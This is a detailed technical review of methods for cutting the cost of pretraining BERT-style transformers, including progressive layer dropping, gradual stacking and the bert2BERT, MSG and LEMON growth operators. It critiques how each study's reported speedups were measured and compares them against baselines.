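Zhang and He trained BERT-Base on Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 2.8 billion words, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each run had 200,000 steps of 4,096 sequences, about 186 passes through the data, on 64 GPUs. The baseline used post-LN with a peak learning rate of 0.0001, while the run with layer dropping used pre-LN with a peak of 0.001. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and took the median score. Their GLUE average is a geometric mean of scores on the validation sets, so it can't be compared with averages from other studies.

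| Run | Passes through the data | Hours | Speedup | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 186 | 38.5 | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| PLD | 186 | 29.2 | 1.3 | 83.2 |
| PLD | 100 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 82.3 |
| PLD | 87 | 13.5 | 2.8 | 81.6 |

At the same number of steps, PLD took 24% less time and scored 1.1 points higher. Zhang and He attribute the small shortfall from 25% to the output layer, which runs on every step. This suggests that skipping layers on a GPU reduces training time by nearly the same proportion as compute.

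The 2.8-times figure is the speedup to equal validation loss. The baseline finished with a loss of 1.75, which PLD reached after 87 passes, but PLD's GLUE score after fine-tuning was then half a point lower than the baseline's. Zhang and He base their main claim, a 2.5-times speedup, on the checkpoint at 100 passes, which scored slightly above the baseline. DeepSpeed's *Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020), which announced the method's release in Microsoft's library for training large models, also gives 2.5. A later Microsoft post, *DeepSpeed*, advertises "2.8 times faster convergence for large model training", although the figure comes from BERT-Base, which was a small model even in 2020.

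These speedups compare a checkpoint from the middle of one run with the end of another. According to the listed settings, the learning rate shrinks by 1% every 1,000 steps after warm-up, which would put it at about 35% of its peak after 100 passes and 14% by the end of the run. Neither model had a fully decayed learning rate. The experiment didn't include a PLD run planned for 100 passes, which might well have scored higher than this checkpoint, or a baseline planned for fewer steps, which might also have reached 82.1 in less than 38.5 hours.

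### Separating the causes

Unlike the baseline, PLD uses pre-LN, trains with a higher learning rate and skips layers. Zhang and He also trained several intermediate versions for the same number of passes. The table gives their GLUE averages and their scores on one large task, MNLI (393,000 training examples and two validation sets), and one small task, CoLA (8,500 training examples).

| Model | Peak learning rate | GLUE | MNLI | CoLA |
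|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN, 12 layers (baseline) | 0.0001 | 82.1 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 52.5 |
| Pre-LN, 12 layers | 0.0001 | 80.2 | 81.6 / 81.6 | 46.4 |
| Pre-LN, 12 layers | 0.001 | 82.6 | 83.6 / 83.7 | 54.6 |
| Pre-LN, 9 layers | 0.001 | 81.8 | 82.7 / 82.9 | 54.7 |
| Pre-LN, constant random dropping | 0.001 | 82.7 | 82.9 / 83.3 | 56.8 |
| Pre-LN, time schedule only | 0.001 | 82.7 | 82.7 / 83.1 | 55.9 |
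| Pre-LN, full PLD schedule | 0.001 | 83.2 | 83.1 / 83.5 | 59.4 |

The learning rate had the largest effect. Raising it tenfold improved the 12-layer pre-LN model's score from 80.2 to 82.6. At the lower rate, pre-LN was worse than post-LN, so moving the normalisation helped only because it made the higher rate possible. At the higher rate, a pre-LN model beat the baseline by half a point without skipping any layers.

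The comparison with the 9-layer model is the best evidence for dropping. Constant random dropping uses about the same compute per step as training 9 layers, but it scored 0.9 points higher and was ahead on both MNLI sets and three of the four smallest tasks. Training 12 layers and skipping a quarter of them at random therefore seems better than training only 9, although the 12-layer model needs a third more layer compute at inference.

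The evidence for the PLD schedule is weaker. It scored 0.5 points above constant dropping and 0.6 above the full-depth pre-LN model, but these leads depend heavily on small tasks. PLD beat the full-depth model by 4.8 points on CoLA, which alone raises the geometric mean by about 0.6. It also did better on two tasks with fewer than 4,000 training examples each. On the four largest tasks it was level or slightly behind, trailing by 0.5 and 0.2 points on the two MNLI sets.

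The tutorial for Zhang and He's released code suggests that scores on the small tasks are unstable. It lists expected PLD scores of 55.8 on CoLA and 82.9 for the GLUE average. The CoLA score is 3.6 points lower than in the paper, although some other tasks score higher. The fine-tuning settings may not match, but the GLUE average differs from the paper's by half of PLD's lead over full-depth pre-LN. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how much results varied between training runs. The five repetitions per task do not measure this, because they repeat only the fine-tuning.

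Zhang and He attribute the gain over constant dropping to the depth part of the schedule, since the time part alone scored no higher than a constant rate. They kept the time part because without it, training in 16-bit arithmetic broke down partway through and they had to switch to slower 32-bit arithmetic. They do not give the average depth of the time-only run. If its limit was also 0.5, it ran about 6 layers per step instead of 9, which would make its score of 82.7 more impressive.

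### What the 2.5-times figure combines

The speedup of about 2.5 is the product of two ratios. PLD matched the baseline's GLUE score after 100 passes instead of 186, a factor of 1.86, and each pass was 1.33 times faster. Only the 1.33 comes directly from skipping layers. The 1.86 combines any effect of dropping on learning with the effects of pre-LN and the higher learning rate.

Microsoft's own post similarly credits layer dropping with the 24% cut in time per sample, but attributes the 53% cut in samples behind the 2.8-times figure to combining dropping with pre-LN and more aggressive learning rates. Zhang and He's loss curves also suggest that the learning rate was essential. They plot loss against training time, and describe the convergence of PLD and the baseline as very close when both used a peak learning rate of 0.0001. PLD therefore had little or no speed advantage at that rate,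 perhaps because pre-LN learned more slowly, which offset the time saved by skipping layers.

The appropriate comparison is with a full-depth pre-LN model trained at the higher learning rate. A second NeurIPS reviewer asked for this baseline because the source of the speedup was unclear without it. The published paper includes such a model but reports only its final score of 82.6, not when it first reached 82.1. It must have reached 82.1 by the end of its run, so ordinary training with pre-LN could account for some of the 1.86. This baseline also matters in practice because, according to the tutorial, DeepSpeed had already made pre-LN its default for BERT, so users of the library would gain only what layer dropping added to pre-LN.

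With better tuning, the post-LN baseline might also have reached the same score in less than 38.5 hours. Zhang and He report learning rates of 0.0001, which worked, and 0.001, which made it diverge, but nothing in between. Fan and colleagues used a peak of 0.0006 for 12-layer post-LN models, with twice the batch size and a longer warm-up.

None of the experiments compares PLD with full-depth pre-LN at equal compute. Such a comparison would train pre-LN for about 150,000 steps, with a learning rate schedule planned for that length, and compare its score with PLD's 83.2 after 200,000 steps. The results show that PLD can skip a quarter of BERT-Base's layer computations with little or no loss in fine-tuned quality, but not whether it is better than training for fewer steps. Kaddour and colleagues tested that in 2023. The loss may also be larger in other models. In *Acceleration of Large Transformer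 Model Training by Sensitivity-Based Layer Dropping* (2023), Zeng, He and colleagues found that PLD with θ̄ = 0.5 raised the validation loss of a GPT-style model with 1.7 billion parameters by 0.276 over 10,000 steps.

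## 2021 to 2023: adding a few layers per stage, and why copied layers learn fast

Growing a model by doubling its depth tends to leave most of the compute in the last stage. In Gong and colleagues' BERT-Base run, that stage took 85% of the layer-steps. Later methods shrank the early model in dimensions besides depth, used a rule to decide when to grow, or added only a few layers at a time.

### Growing width and input length too

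*On the Transformer Growth for Progressive BERT Training* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes CompoundGrow, which starts with a shallow, narrow model that reads a shortened input. The method adds depth by ordinary stacking. For width, it starts each feed-forward sub-layer with half its inner units and duplicates them at growth, using *Net2Net*'s function-preserving rule. To shorten the input, the first attention sub-layer averages neighbouring unmasked tokens in pairs, so the layers above process far fewer vectors.

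BERT-Base trains for 200,000 steps at 3 layers, 200,000 at 6 and 300,000 at 12, all with the narrow sub-layers and shortened input. The full model then trains for the last 300,000 steps. Gu and colleagues compared this with plain stacking, which used 300,000 steps at 3 layers, 400,000 at 6 and 300,000 at 12.

The reported FLOP speedups are 68.7% for stacking and 107.1% for CompoundGrow, which correspond to savings of 41% and 52%. These figures are estimated from the forward pass alone. Measured training time fell by 39% and 42%, so narrowing the model and shortening its input, as CompoundGrow does, saved another 11 percentage points of FLOPs but only 3 points of time.

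After fine-tuning, CompoundGrow matched the baseline's GLUE average of 78.3 and stacking averaged 79.1, though much of stacking's lead came from the small CoLA task. On MNLI the three models were within 0.2 points of each other. All the runs took a million steps, and no baseline was planned for 590,000 steps, which would have matched stacking's compute.

The stacked run also shows that doubling can work with a shorter last stage than Gong and colleagues used. The full model trained for only 30% of the steps with no visible harm, although those steps still accounted for 52% of the layer-steps.

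### Choosing when to grow

In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 models and looked for a principled way to choose when to grow them. A small model's loss falls quickly per FLOP at first and then levels off, while a large model's loss falls more slowly at first but ends lower. The small model should therefore grow just as its loss begins to level off.

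Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law describes these curves. For a model with N weights (leaving out the embeddings) after S training steps, the loss is approximately

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

where N_c, S_c and the two exponents are constants fitted to experiments. The compute is about 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens per step. Together, the formulas determine which model sizes and stage lengths reach a target loss with the least compute. But fitting the constants takes many runs, so Shen and colleagues used a shortcut. They measured how much the loss fell per unit of compute, grew the model when this slope reached one threshold, and stopped training the final model when it reached another. By their analysis the thresholds do not depend on model size, so small trial runs can supply them.

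The procedure requires a growth operator, the rule that sets the larger model's weights. The operator should leave the loss unchanged. It should also preserve what Shen and colleagues call the training dynamics, meaning that the grown model should improve as fast per FLOP as an ordinary model of the same size would from the same loss.

To double the depth, they insert a new layer after every existing one and set all its biases, and the scale and offset of both its normalisations, to zero. Both sub-layers then receive zeros and add nothing, so the new layer passes its input on unchanged. Adam's running averages carry over for the old layers and start at zero for the new ones. The learning rate continues from the point in the large model's schedule where a large model trained from scratch would have reached the current loss. Resetting all of Adam's averages or restarting the learning rate schedule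 made training unstable.

The savings shrank as training went on. For a 24-layer model, one doubling saved 37% of the compute needed to match ordinary training at 5,000 steps, 11% at 10,000 steps and 6% at 14,000. The savings fell less for a 12-layer model, from 25% at the first of its three stopping points to 20% at the other two. Shen and colleagues considered about 10,000 steps the efficient point to stop training the larger model. Those 10,000 steps cover only 5.2 billion tokens, or about seven per parameter, and the trend suggests that a longer run would save less than 6%.

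They objected to copying layers because the loss jumps at the switch and the model uses compute to recover. But when they tested rival operators, including Gong and colleagues' copying, they described only one as falling well short of the target model afterwards, and that operator widens the model. The test therefore gives little reason to think that copying layers leaves the final model much worse.

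### Gradual stacking

In *Efficient Training of Language Models using Few-Shot Learning*, Reddi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) argued instead that learning fast after growth matters more than preserving the loss. Their method, gradual stacking, still copies layers, but only a few at a time. The number of layers added per stage is called the stack size.

Take a model with six layers, A B C D E F from bottom to top, and a stack size of 3. Reddi and colleagues tested two ways to reach nine layers:

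- Pre-stacking copies the bottom layers and gives A B C A B C D E F.
- Post-stacking copies the top layers and gives A B C D E F D E F.

All layers then train together. The researchers also tried single-shot stacking, which trains one small model and then stacks copies of it to reach full depth in one step.

Their best recipe for the 24-layer BERT-Large divides a million training steps equally among six stages. It starts with 4 layers and adds copies of the top 4 at the start of each later stage.

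| Stage | Layers | New layers start as | Steps | Layer-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | random weights | 166,667 | 0.67 million |
| 2 | 8 | copies of layers 1–4 | 166,667 | 1.33 million |
| 3 | 12 | copies of layers 5–8 | 166,667 | 2.00 million |
| 4 | 16 | copies of layers 9–12 | 166,667 | 2.67 million |
| 5 | 20 | copies of layers 13–16 | 166,667 | 3.33 million |
| 6 | 24 | copies of layers 17–20 | 166,667 | 4.00 million |
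| Total | – | – | 1,000,000 | 14.00 million |

The baseline needs 24 million layer-steps, so the schedule uses 58% as much compute, and the last stage accounts for 29% of the schedule's total. Doubling from 3 layers, with two thirds of the steps at full depth, would take 18.3 million layer-steps, 87% of them in the last stage.

Stages can differ in length. Proportional allocation gives stage i of k a share i/(1 + 2 + … + k) of the steps. In the example, the stages would grow from 48,000 steps to 286,000, and the average depth would be 17.3 layers, up from 14 with equal stages. Inverse proportional allocation makes each share proportional to 1/i, so the first stage would last 408,000 steps and the last 68,000, for an average depth of 9.8 layers.

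### Results on BERT

The BERT-Base runs lasted 675,000 steps and the BERT-Large runs lasted a million. The speedups below compare steps per hour over a whole run, so they don't account for the final loss. Reddi and colleagues attribute the "two thirds last" allocation to the 2019 method.

| Growth | Stage lengths | BERT-Base speedup | BERT-Base loss | BERT-Large speedup | BERT-Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
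| None (baseline) | – | 1.00 | 1.739 | 1.00 | 1.443 |
| Doubling | two thirds last | 1.23 | 1.810 | 1.24 | 1.403 |
| Doubling | equal | 1.59 | 1.777 | 1.77 | 1.486 |
| Doubling | proportional | 1.29 | 1.737 | 1.28 | 1.673 |
| Doubling | inverse proportional | 2.02 | 1.853 | 2.72 | 1.650 |
| Gradual | equal | 1.50 | 1.689 | 1.64 | 1.384 |
| Gradual | proportional | 1.29 | 1.671 | 1.35 | 1.416 |
| Gradual | inverse proportional | 1.77 | 1.801 | 2.11 | 1.435 |

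With equal stages, doubling is faster than gradual stacking because it spends more of the run at small depths, but it ends with a higher loss than the baseline and needs a longer last stage to match it. Gradual stacking with equal stages beat the baseline by 0.050 on BERT-Base and 0.059 on BERT-Large.

A lower loss from less compute is stronger evidence than the ties in earlier experiments. The baseline had a higher loss even with all its steps, and cutting some of them should not help it. Every run's learning rate also fell to zero at the end.

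But the stacked and baseline runs used different learning-rate schedules. Each stage of the stacked run warmed up to a rate of 0.0001 over 10,000 steps. The rate then stayed constant in every stage except the last, where it fell. The baseline had only one stage, so its rate began to fall after step 10,000. As a result, the learning rate averaged almost 90% of its peak in the stacked BERT-Large run, compared with about 50% in the baseline. A full-depth run that held its rate just as long would separate the effect of stacking from that of the schedule, but the published tables do not include one.

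The results are also uneven. Doubling BERT-Large with proportional stages gave a loss of 1.673, far worse than the loss with either a longer or a shorter last stage. Reddi and colleagues report only one loss per setting, so differences of a few hundredths between allocation rules are hard to interpret.

The stack size had a large effect on BERT-Base. Adding one layer at a time gave a loss of 1.873, two gave 1.803, three gave 1.689, four gave 1.746 and six gave 1.775. Only a stack size of three beat the baseline. BERT-Large was less sensitive to stack size, and every size from 2 to 12 did better than ordinary training. Copying the top layers worked better than copying the bottom ones, with losses of 1.689 versus 1.731 on BERT-Base and 1.384 versus 1.415 on BERT-Large.

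Single-shot stacking never matched the baseline on BERT-Base. On BERT-Large, training 8 layers for 400,000 steps and then repeating them three times gave a loss of 1.389, almost as low as with gradual stacking, but the speedup was only 1.34. Two of the three runs that started with 4 layers diverged. By contrast, Bu found no benefit from growing GPT-2 in several stages instead of one, so the advantage of gradual growth may depend on the model and the learning rate schedule.

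Reddi and colleagues also shortened the input in the early stages, as Gu and colleagues had done. They used 128 tokens for the first two stages, 256 for the next two and 512 for the last two. This raised the BERT-Large speedup to 2.44, and the loss, at 1.429, was still slightly below the baseline's.

After fine-tuning, the gradually stacked models beat the baseline on MNLI by 0.6 points for BERT-Base and 0.8 for BERT-Large. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, they scored 0.1 points lower for BERT-Base and 0.4 points higher for BERT-Large. The paper labels these scores SQuAD 2.0, but 89.6 for an ordinary BERT-Base looks more like version 1.1, since Gu and colleagues' BERT-Base scored 90.2 on version 1.1 and 80.4 on 2.0.

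### Do similar attention patterns explain the speed?

If copying works because of the similar attention patterns that Gong and colleagues saw, training should not have to move the copied weights far from where they start.

Reddi and colleagues tested this by growing BERT-Base with either copied or random new layers. After the first switch, from 3 layers to 6, the copied version overtook the random one in about 8,000 steps, and much of the final gap between the runs appeared during that stage. The new layers' query and key matrices, which determine the attention pattern, received much larger gradients when they started as copies, but they moved about as far from their starting values as the random ones. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so larger gradients don't necessarily move the weights further. Over the whole run, the copied upper layers moved somewhat less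 than the random ones.

Copying therefore seems to provide weights that can learn, rather than weights already close to their final values. This also fits poorly with Bu's analysis of growth for convex losses, in which copying helps if the new weights start closer to their optimum than random ones would. But a deep network has many good solutions, so the distance a weight travels is only a rough guide to how far it was from a good value.

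Similarity between layers can also result from copying. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* that swapping whole blocks of layers did less damage to grown language models than to ordinary ones. Their growth method copies layers from the middle of the stack, not the top. *UpLoop* also copies middle layers in its last growth step, keeping the first and last quarters of the layers and putting three copies of the middle half between them.

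### Copied layers as fast learners

Reddi and colleagues' own explanation is that a trained language model is a good few-shot learner, meaning that it adapts to a new but related task after very little training. For a copied block, the new task is to process the output of the layers below. They give a theorem with three assumptions:

- The copied block learns quickly. For any input that is not too distorted, c training steps bring its loss to within δ of the best that any block of its size could reach.
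- Training the whole model for a given number of steps works at least as well as training only the new block.
- Each stage lasts longer than c steps.

Therefore, c steps after growth, the whole model's loss is at most δ above the lowest loss any new block could achieve on top of the old model.

The proof relates the old model's loss to the distortion of the block's input. If that loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by e, the absolute differences between the predicted and true word probabilities, summed over all words, are at most √(2e) on average. If the block tolerates that much distortion, then by the first assumption it learns quickly while the old layers stay fixed. By the second assumption, training those layers as well does no harm.

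The theorem leaves most of the question of why copied layers learn fast unanswered, because its first assumption is that they do. That assumption is also demanding. With an excess loss of 0.5, the permitted difference is 1 out of a maximum of 2, so the block has to handle inputs whose implied predictions put up to half of the probability on the wrong words. Agarwal, Awasthi and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent*, call the assumptions "fairly strong and hard to verify". The theorem also does not compare stacking with training the full model from the start, so it does not predict any saving in compute.

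Reddi and colleagues' supporting experiment is more informative. They trained models of 3, 6 and 9 layers and saved each at four points. They placed each saved model on top of the same partly trained 3-layer BERT, trained the combination and recorded its loss. Models that scored higher on MNLI or SQuAD after fine-tuning also gave lower losses when stacked. On both measures, some small models with long training beat larger ones with short training, so size alone did not explain the pattern.

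The theory predicts that correlation, but it would also appear if longer training improved everything about a model. Fine-tuning on MNLI also took 36,813 steps, so it is a poor test of learning from a few examples. In the same study, stacking two separately trained 6-layer models gave a lower loss than stacking one on a copy of itself, which also hints that a block's quality matters. However, this comparison covers only the final 100,000 steps and leaves out the compute used to train the second model.

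### Stacking as accelerated gradient descent

Agarwal and colleagues treat each stage of growth as one step of an optimisation method. Write F_t for the function that the model computes after stage t. Ordinary gradient descent moves from F_t in the direction that lowers the loss ℓ fastest:

F_{t+1} = F_t − η∇ℓ(F_t)

Nesterov's accelerated method first continues a little way in the direction of the previous step, and only then follows the gradient:

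G = F_t + β(F_t − F_{t−1}), then F_{t+1} = G − η∇ℓ(G)

Here η is the step size, and β, a number below 1, sets how much of the previous step to repeat. On suitable problems this method needs far fewer steps.

Suppose the model is a sum of parts, F_t = f_1 + … + f_t, as in boosting, which adds simple predictors one at a time. If the next part starts at zero, training begins from F_t, and the stage is a step of ordinary gradient descent. A random start makes that step noisy. If the part starts as a copy of f_t, training begins from F_t + f_t. Since f_t = F_t − F_{t−1}, the copy repeats the previous step, as Nesterov's method does, and the match is exact if the copy is multiplied by Nesterov's momentum coefficient β.

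In a residual network the match is only approximate. The copied layer receives F_t, while the original received F_{t−1}, so they don't add exactly the same thing. The difference is small if each layer changes its input only slightly.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that stacking accelerates training in residual networks whose layers are all linear. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and that the first layers already put the network near the optimum. Each stage trains only the newest layer, which starts from β times the previous layer's weights. After T stages, the excess loss shrinks roughly like exp(−T/√κ), compared with exp(−T/κ) when new layers start at zero. The condition number κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. With κ = 100, reducing the excess loss by a factor of e would take on the order of 10 stages rather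 than 100.

BERT differs greatly from this setting. Its layers are nonlinear, all of them train at every stage, and each stage lasts more than 100,000 updates rather than one idealised step. A gradual stacking run also has only four to six stages, which is few for a result about the rate of improvement per stage. Agarwal and colleagues say that proving the result for general residual networks is still an open problem.

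Their experiments with linear networks matched the predictions when the optimum was close to the identity. Stacking followed Nesterov's method closely and beat ordinary gradient descent when κ was large. When the optimum was further away, the loss of the stacked network rose sharply in the early stages before falling. On BERT-Base, copied layers clearly beat random ones over four stages. Adding a trainable β, starting at 0.9 or 0.99, slightly improved the final loss. But a multiplier so close to 1 barely changes the method, so this tests the theory only weakly.

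The account explains why layers that start as the identity learned slowly in Gong and colleagues' controls. It fits less well with Bu's finding that random and copied layers both worked well when growing from a single layer. It also does not explain why adding one layer at a time, the case closest to the theory, gave Reddi and colleagues the worst result of any stack size they tried, on both models. Bu also found that repeating only the last layer was worse than copying all of them. Copying a block of several different layers seems to matter, and none of the three explanations predicts how large the block should be.

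### Choosing an operator after 200 steps

Without a reliable theory for choosing a growth operator, one can try several briefly and keep the best. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) began by checking how soon the best operator can be identified. They trained a 12-layer BERT-Base for 500,000 steps and grew it to 16 layers in 30 ways. The operators differed in where they put the new layers, whether they interleaved them with old ones or kept them in blocks, and whether they copied old layers or initialized new ones randomly. They then trained each 16-layer model for another 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

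The loss immediately after growth correlated negatively with the final loss (−0.51), so operators that disrupted the model more tended to finish better. The loss after 5,000 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss. The operator that finished best was already ahead after about 50 steps, and Karp and colleagues chose 200 steps as a safe point to pick the operator.

| How to choose the operator | BERT-Base, final loss | 1.1-billion-parameter model, final loss |
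|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at the moment of growth | 1.7875 | 2.1398 |
| Always copy the top block | 1.7747 | 2.1357 |
| Lowest loss after a short trial | 1.7461 | 2.1268 |
| Best of all 30 in hindsight | 1.7461 | 2.1254 |

The larger model trained on a mixture of next-word prediction and filling in missing text. Its ranking of operators took longer to settle, so the trial lasted 2,000 steps. In both models, the operator that put random layers on top had the lowest loss at the moment of growth. These layers have small weights and hardly change the output at first, so the loss is low before they are trained, but this does not indicate how well they will learn.

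Karp and colleagues then used the trial at every switch of a gradual stacking run for BERT-Large, choosing only among ways of copying. The final loss was 1.5301, compared with 1.5432 for always copying the top four layers. The 93 trials over the five switches ran for 200 steps each and came to at most 2.4% of the run's layer-steps.

The gain of 0.013 is small, and Karp and colleagues could do only one run per operator. They also held the learning rate constant to the end of both BERT-Large runs. Lowering it would have reduced both losses and might have changed the gap between them.

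The evidence against judging an operator by its loss at the moment of growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular gain. A model can recover quickly from a jump in loss. In Reddi and colleagues' comparison, copied layers made up for their worse start in about 8,000 steps of a 150,000-step stage. Shen and colleagues were right that recovery uses some compute, but the result of a brief trial reflects both that compute and whatever the new layers gain from it. The trial also does not rule out operators that preserve the function. Some of the 30 came close, raising the loss from 1.823 to only about 1.825, but none preserved the function exactly, whereas Shen and colleagues' identity layers do.

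## 2021 to 2023: how the growth operators of bert2BERT, MSG and LEMON differ

Gradual stacking adds layers but keeps their width the same. bert2BERT, MSG and LEMON were designed to reuse a trained model that is narrower as well as shallower than the new one. Chen and colleagues introduced bert2BERT in 2021. In 2023, Yao, Zhang and colleagues introduced MSG in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, and Wang, Su and colleagues introduced LEMON in a paper of the same name.

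A model's width, d, is the length of the vector that represents each token. Widening a model from 512 to BERT-Base's 768, with proportionally more attention heads and feed-forward units, gives each layer 2.25 times as many weights. The methods differ mainly in how they set the larger model's weights and in whether it starts with exactly the same outputs as the smaller model. MSG and LEMON preserve the outputs exactly, but the faster of bert2BERT's two initializations does not.

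### Where the copied layers go

The table shows two ways to arrange copied layers when a 6-layer model grows. The numbers refer to the original layers, from bottom to top.

| Growth | New order | Methods that use this placement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9, top three copied onto the end | 1-2-3-4-5-6-4-5-6 | bert2BERT, gradual stacking |
| 6 to 9, each copy beside its source | 1-2-3-4-4-5-5-6-6 | LEMON |
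| 6 to 12, doubling the whole stack | 1-2-3-4-5-6-1-2-3-4-5-6 | bert2BERT, MSG, progressive stacking |
| 6 to 12, each copy beside its source | 1-1-2-2-3-3-4-4-5-5-6-6 | LEMON |

bert2BERT repeats the whole stack as many times as will fit, then fills any remaining places with copies of the top layers. LEMON can duplicate any selection of layers, although its experiments either double the depth or leave it unchanged.

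The order of the layers determines what each copy receives as input. In 1-2-3-4-5-6-4-5-6, the six original layers keep their usual inputs, but the copy of layer 4 receives the output of layer 6 instead of layer 3. In 1-2-3-4-4-5-5-6-6, each copy receives the output of the layer it was copied from, which is only one layer later than the input its weights were trained on. But the original layers 5 and 6 now have new layers below them, so their inputs also change unless the new layers start as the identity.

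Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, mention one argument for the second order. A residual network resembles a numerical simulation that moves a vector along a path in small steps, so repeating each layer in place is roughly like simulating the same path with more steps. The analogy is loose, because a finer simulation would also make each step smaller. A direct comparison of the three methods' depth rules under one training recipe came in 2024.

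### Two problems with added width

The *Net2Net* rule copies units and splits their outgoing weights equally. In a transformer, this doesn't preserve the network's function, because layer normalisation depends on the mean and standard deviation of the whole vector, and copying only some entries changes both.

Suppose a vector (2, 4, 9) grows from three numbers to five. The table compares how the three methods would normalise it, ignoring the learned scale and offset.

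| Method | Widened vector | Mean | Standard deviation | First three numbers after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 2, 4, 9 | 5.0 | 2.94 | −1.02, −0.34, 1.36 |
| bert2BERT: copy some entries | 2, 4, 9, 2, 4 | 4.2 | 2.56 | −0.86, −0.08, 1.87 |
| MSG: ignore new entries | 2, 4, 9, 0, 0 | 5.0 | 2.94 | −1.02, −0.34, 1.36 |
| LEMON: fill with the mean, then rescale | 2, 4, 9, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 | −1.02, −0.34, 1.36 |

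Copying is exact only if it repeats every entry equally often, which means at least doubling the width. Yao and colleagues point out that a model that must end at width 768 would then have to start at 384 or less, although 512 may be a better starting width.

The second problem is symmetry. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights, so two copies with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates at every step. The copies therefore stay identical, and the larger model has no more capacity than the original.

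It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Scaling Smart* (2024) reports that copied weights drifted apart during training without any special treatment. It suggests that this may be due to random operations such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step.

### bert2BERT: copying units, or borrowing them from the next layer

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to widen a trained 12-layer model from a hidden size of 512 to 768. The first, function-preserving initialization (FPI), applies the *Net2Net* rule throughout the transformer. For each of the 256 new dimensions in the token vector, it copies a randomly chosen existing one. Residual connections add vectors dimension by dimension, so every layer must use the same choices. FPI copies whole attention heads.

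Because of the normalisation problem, FPI preserves the outputs only approximately. The loss rose from 1.67 to 1.70 at growth, which Chen and colleagues considered negligible. Doubling the width of a 384-wide model left the loss at 1.89. Copying the weights of a 512-wide model into a 768-wide one and filling the rest with random weights gave a loss of 6.45. An entirely random model had a loss of 10.42, about the same as guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

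The second method, advanced knowledge initialization (AKI), takes the new heads and feed-forward units from the next layer up. Layer 3, for example, keeps its own eight heads and gains four from layer 4. The copied heads differ from layer 3's own, which breaks the symmetry. Chen and colleagues also expected higher layers to contain more advanced knowledge that would help the model learn. Taking the new heads and units from the layer below worked less well.

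AKI started with a higher loss than FPI, but its loss fell faster. It reached the baseline's final loss with 38.4% fewer FLOPs, compared with 30.4% for FPI and 12.2% for copying with random filling. FPI's loss rose for a while at the start of training, perhaps because breaking the symmetry took time.

Chen and colleagues then added a first stage of training that resembles layer dropping and uses less compute. Each step randomly picks a sub-model made of the bottom 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers and updates only its top three layers and the output layer. If all four depths are equally likely, this takes less than 40% of the layer compute of an ordinary step. Five passes through the data in this mode, followed by ordinary training, raised the compute saving from 38.4% to 45.2%. That gain is about what the skipped work alone would save, so the partial steps seem to have been nearly as useful as full ones.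 With twenty such passes, the model failed to match the baseline's loss within the planned 40 passes.

The grown model uses the baseline's learning rate schedule, with a new warm-up to 0.0001 and a length of 40 passes. It therefore matches the baseline's loss well before its own schedule ends.

Both models behind the 45.2% saving have 12 layers, so only the width grew. When Chen and colleagues started from a 6-layer model of width 512 and grew both depth and width, the saving was 23.9%. They added depth by plain stacking, which does not preserve the model's outputs.

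### MSG: phasing in the new parts

MSG multiplies the output of every new part by a mask, a number that starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over 5,000 steps. The new parts contribute nothing at the moment of growth, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same, whatever the new weights are. Once the mask reaches 1, the model is an ordinary transformer of the larger size.

For a new layer with input x, the rule is

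y = c · Layer(x) + (1 − c) · x

where c is the mask. In a pre-LN model, Layer(x) is x plus whatever the layer adds, so the mask simply scales the addition. This resembles the gate in progressive layer dropping, except that c rises steadily instead of switching between 0 and 1 at random. The rule also works in post-LN models, because the mixing happens after the layer's normalisation. Shen and colleagues' method of zeroing the normalisation weights would make a new post-LN layer output only zeros.

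Layer normalisation uses the same masks. For a widened vector x with masks cᵢ, it calculates

μ = Σ cᵢxᵢ / Σ cᵢ, and σ² = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / Σ cᵢ

New entries start with no influence on the mean or standard deviation and gain it gradually.

Because the masks preserve the network's function, the new weights can take any values. Yao and colleagues initialize new width with small random values, which avoids the symmetry problem, and new layers with stacked copies of existing ones. Adam's running averages carry over for the old weights and start from zero for the new ones. The learning rate declines linearly but returns to its maximum at the first two growth steps.

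MSG also grows only one dimension at a time. In short trial runs, extra layers slowed each step considerably but did little to improve early learning, so the BERT-Large schedule adds most of the depth late.

| Steps | Width | Feed-forward units | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200,000 | 768 | 1,024 | 12 | 6 |
| 200,000–400,000 | 768 | 4,096 | 12 | 6 |
| 400,000–500,000 | 768 | 4,096 | 12 | 12 |
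| 500,000–600,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 12 | 12 |
| 600,000–700,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 12 |
| 700,000–900,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 | 24 |

The full-size model trains for less than a quarter of the steps. Counting the weights in the layers, the whole run uses about 38% of the baseline's compute. It took 32 hours and 10 minutes, 45% of the baseline's 70 hours and 48 minutes, which matches the reported speedup of 2.2. The grown model averaged 83.2 on GLUE and the baseline 82.2. For BERT-Base, the speedup was 1.8, and the grown model averaged 81.0 to the baseline's 80.7.

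Two features of the baseline make these speedups look larger. The baseline trained for a million steps, while the grown models trained for only 900,000. At equal steps, the ratios would be about 2.0 for BERT-Large and 1.6 for BERT-Base. The BERT-Large runs also used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate Reddi and colleagues used for the same model. A baseline with a higher rate might have learned faster, and the grown model had an advantage because its learning rate returned to the peak twice.

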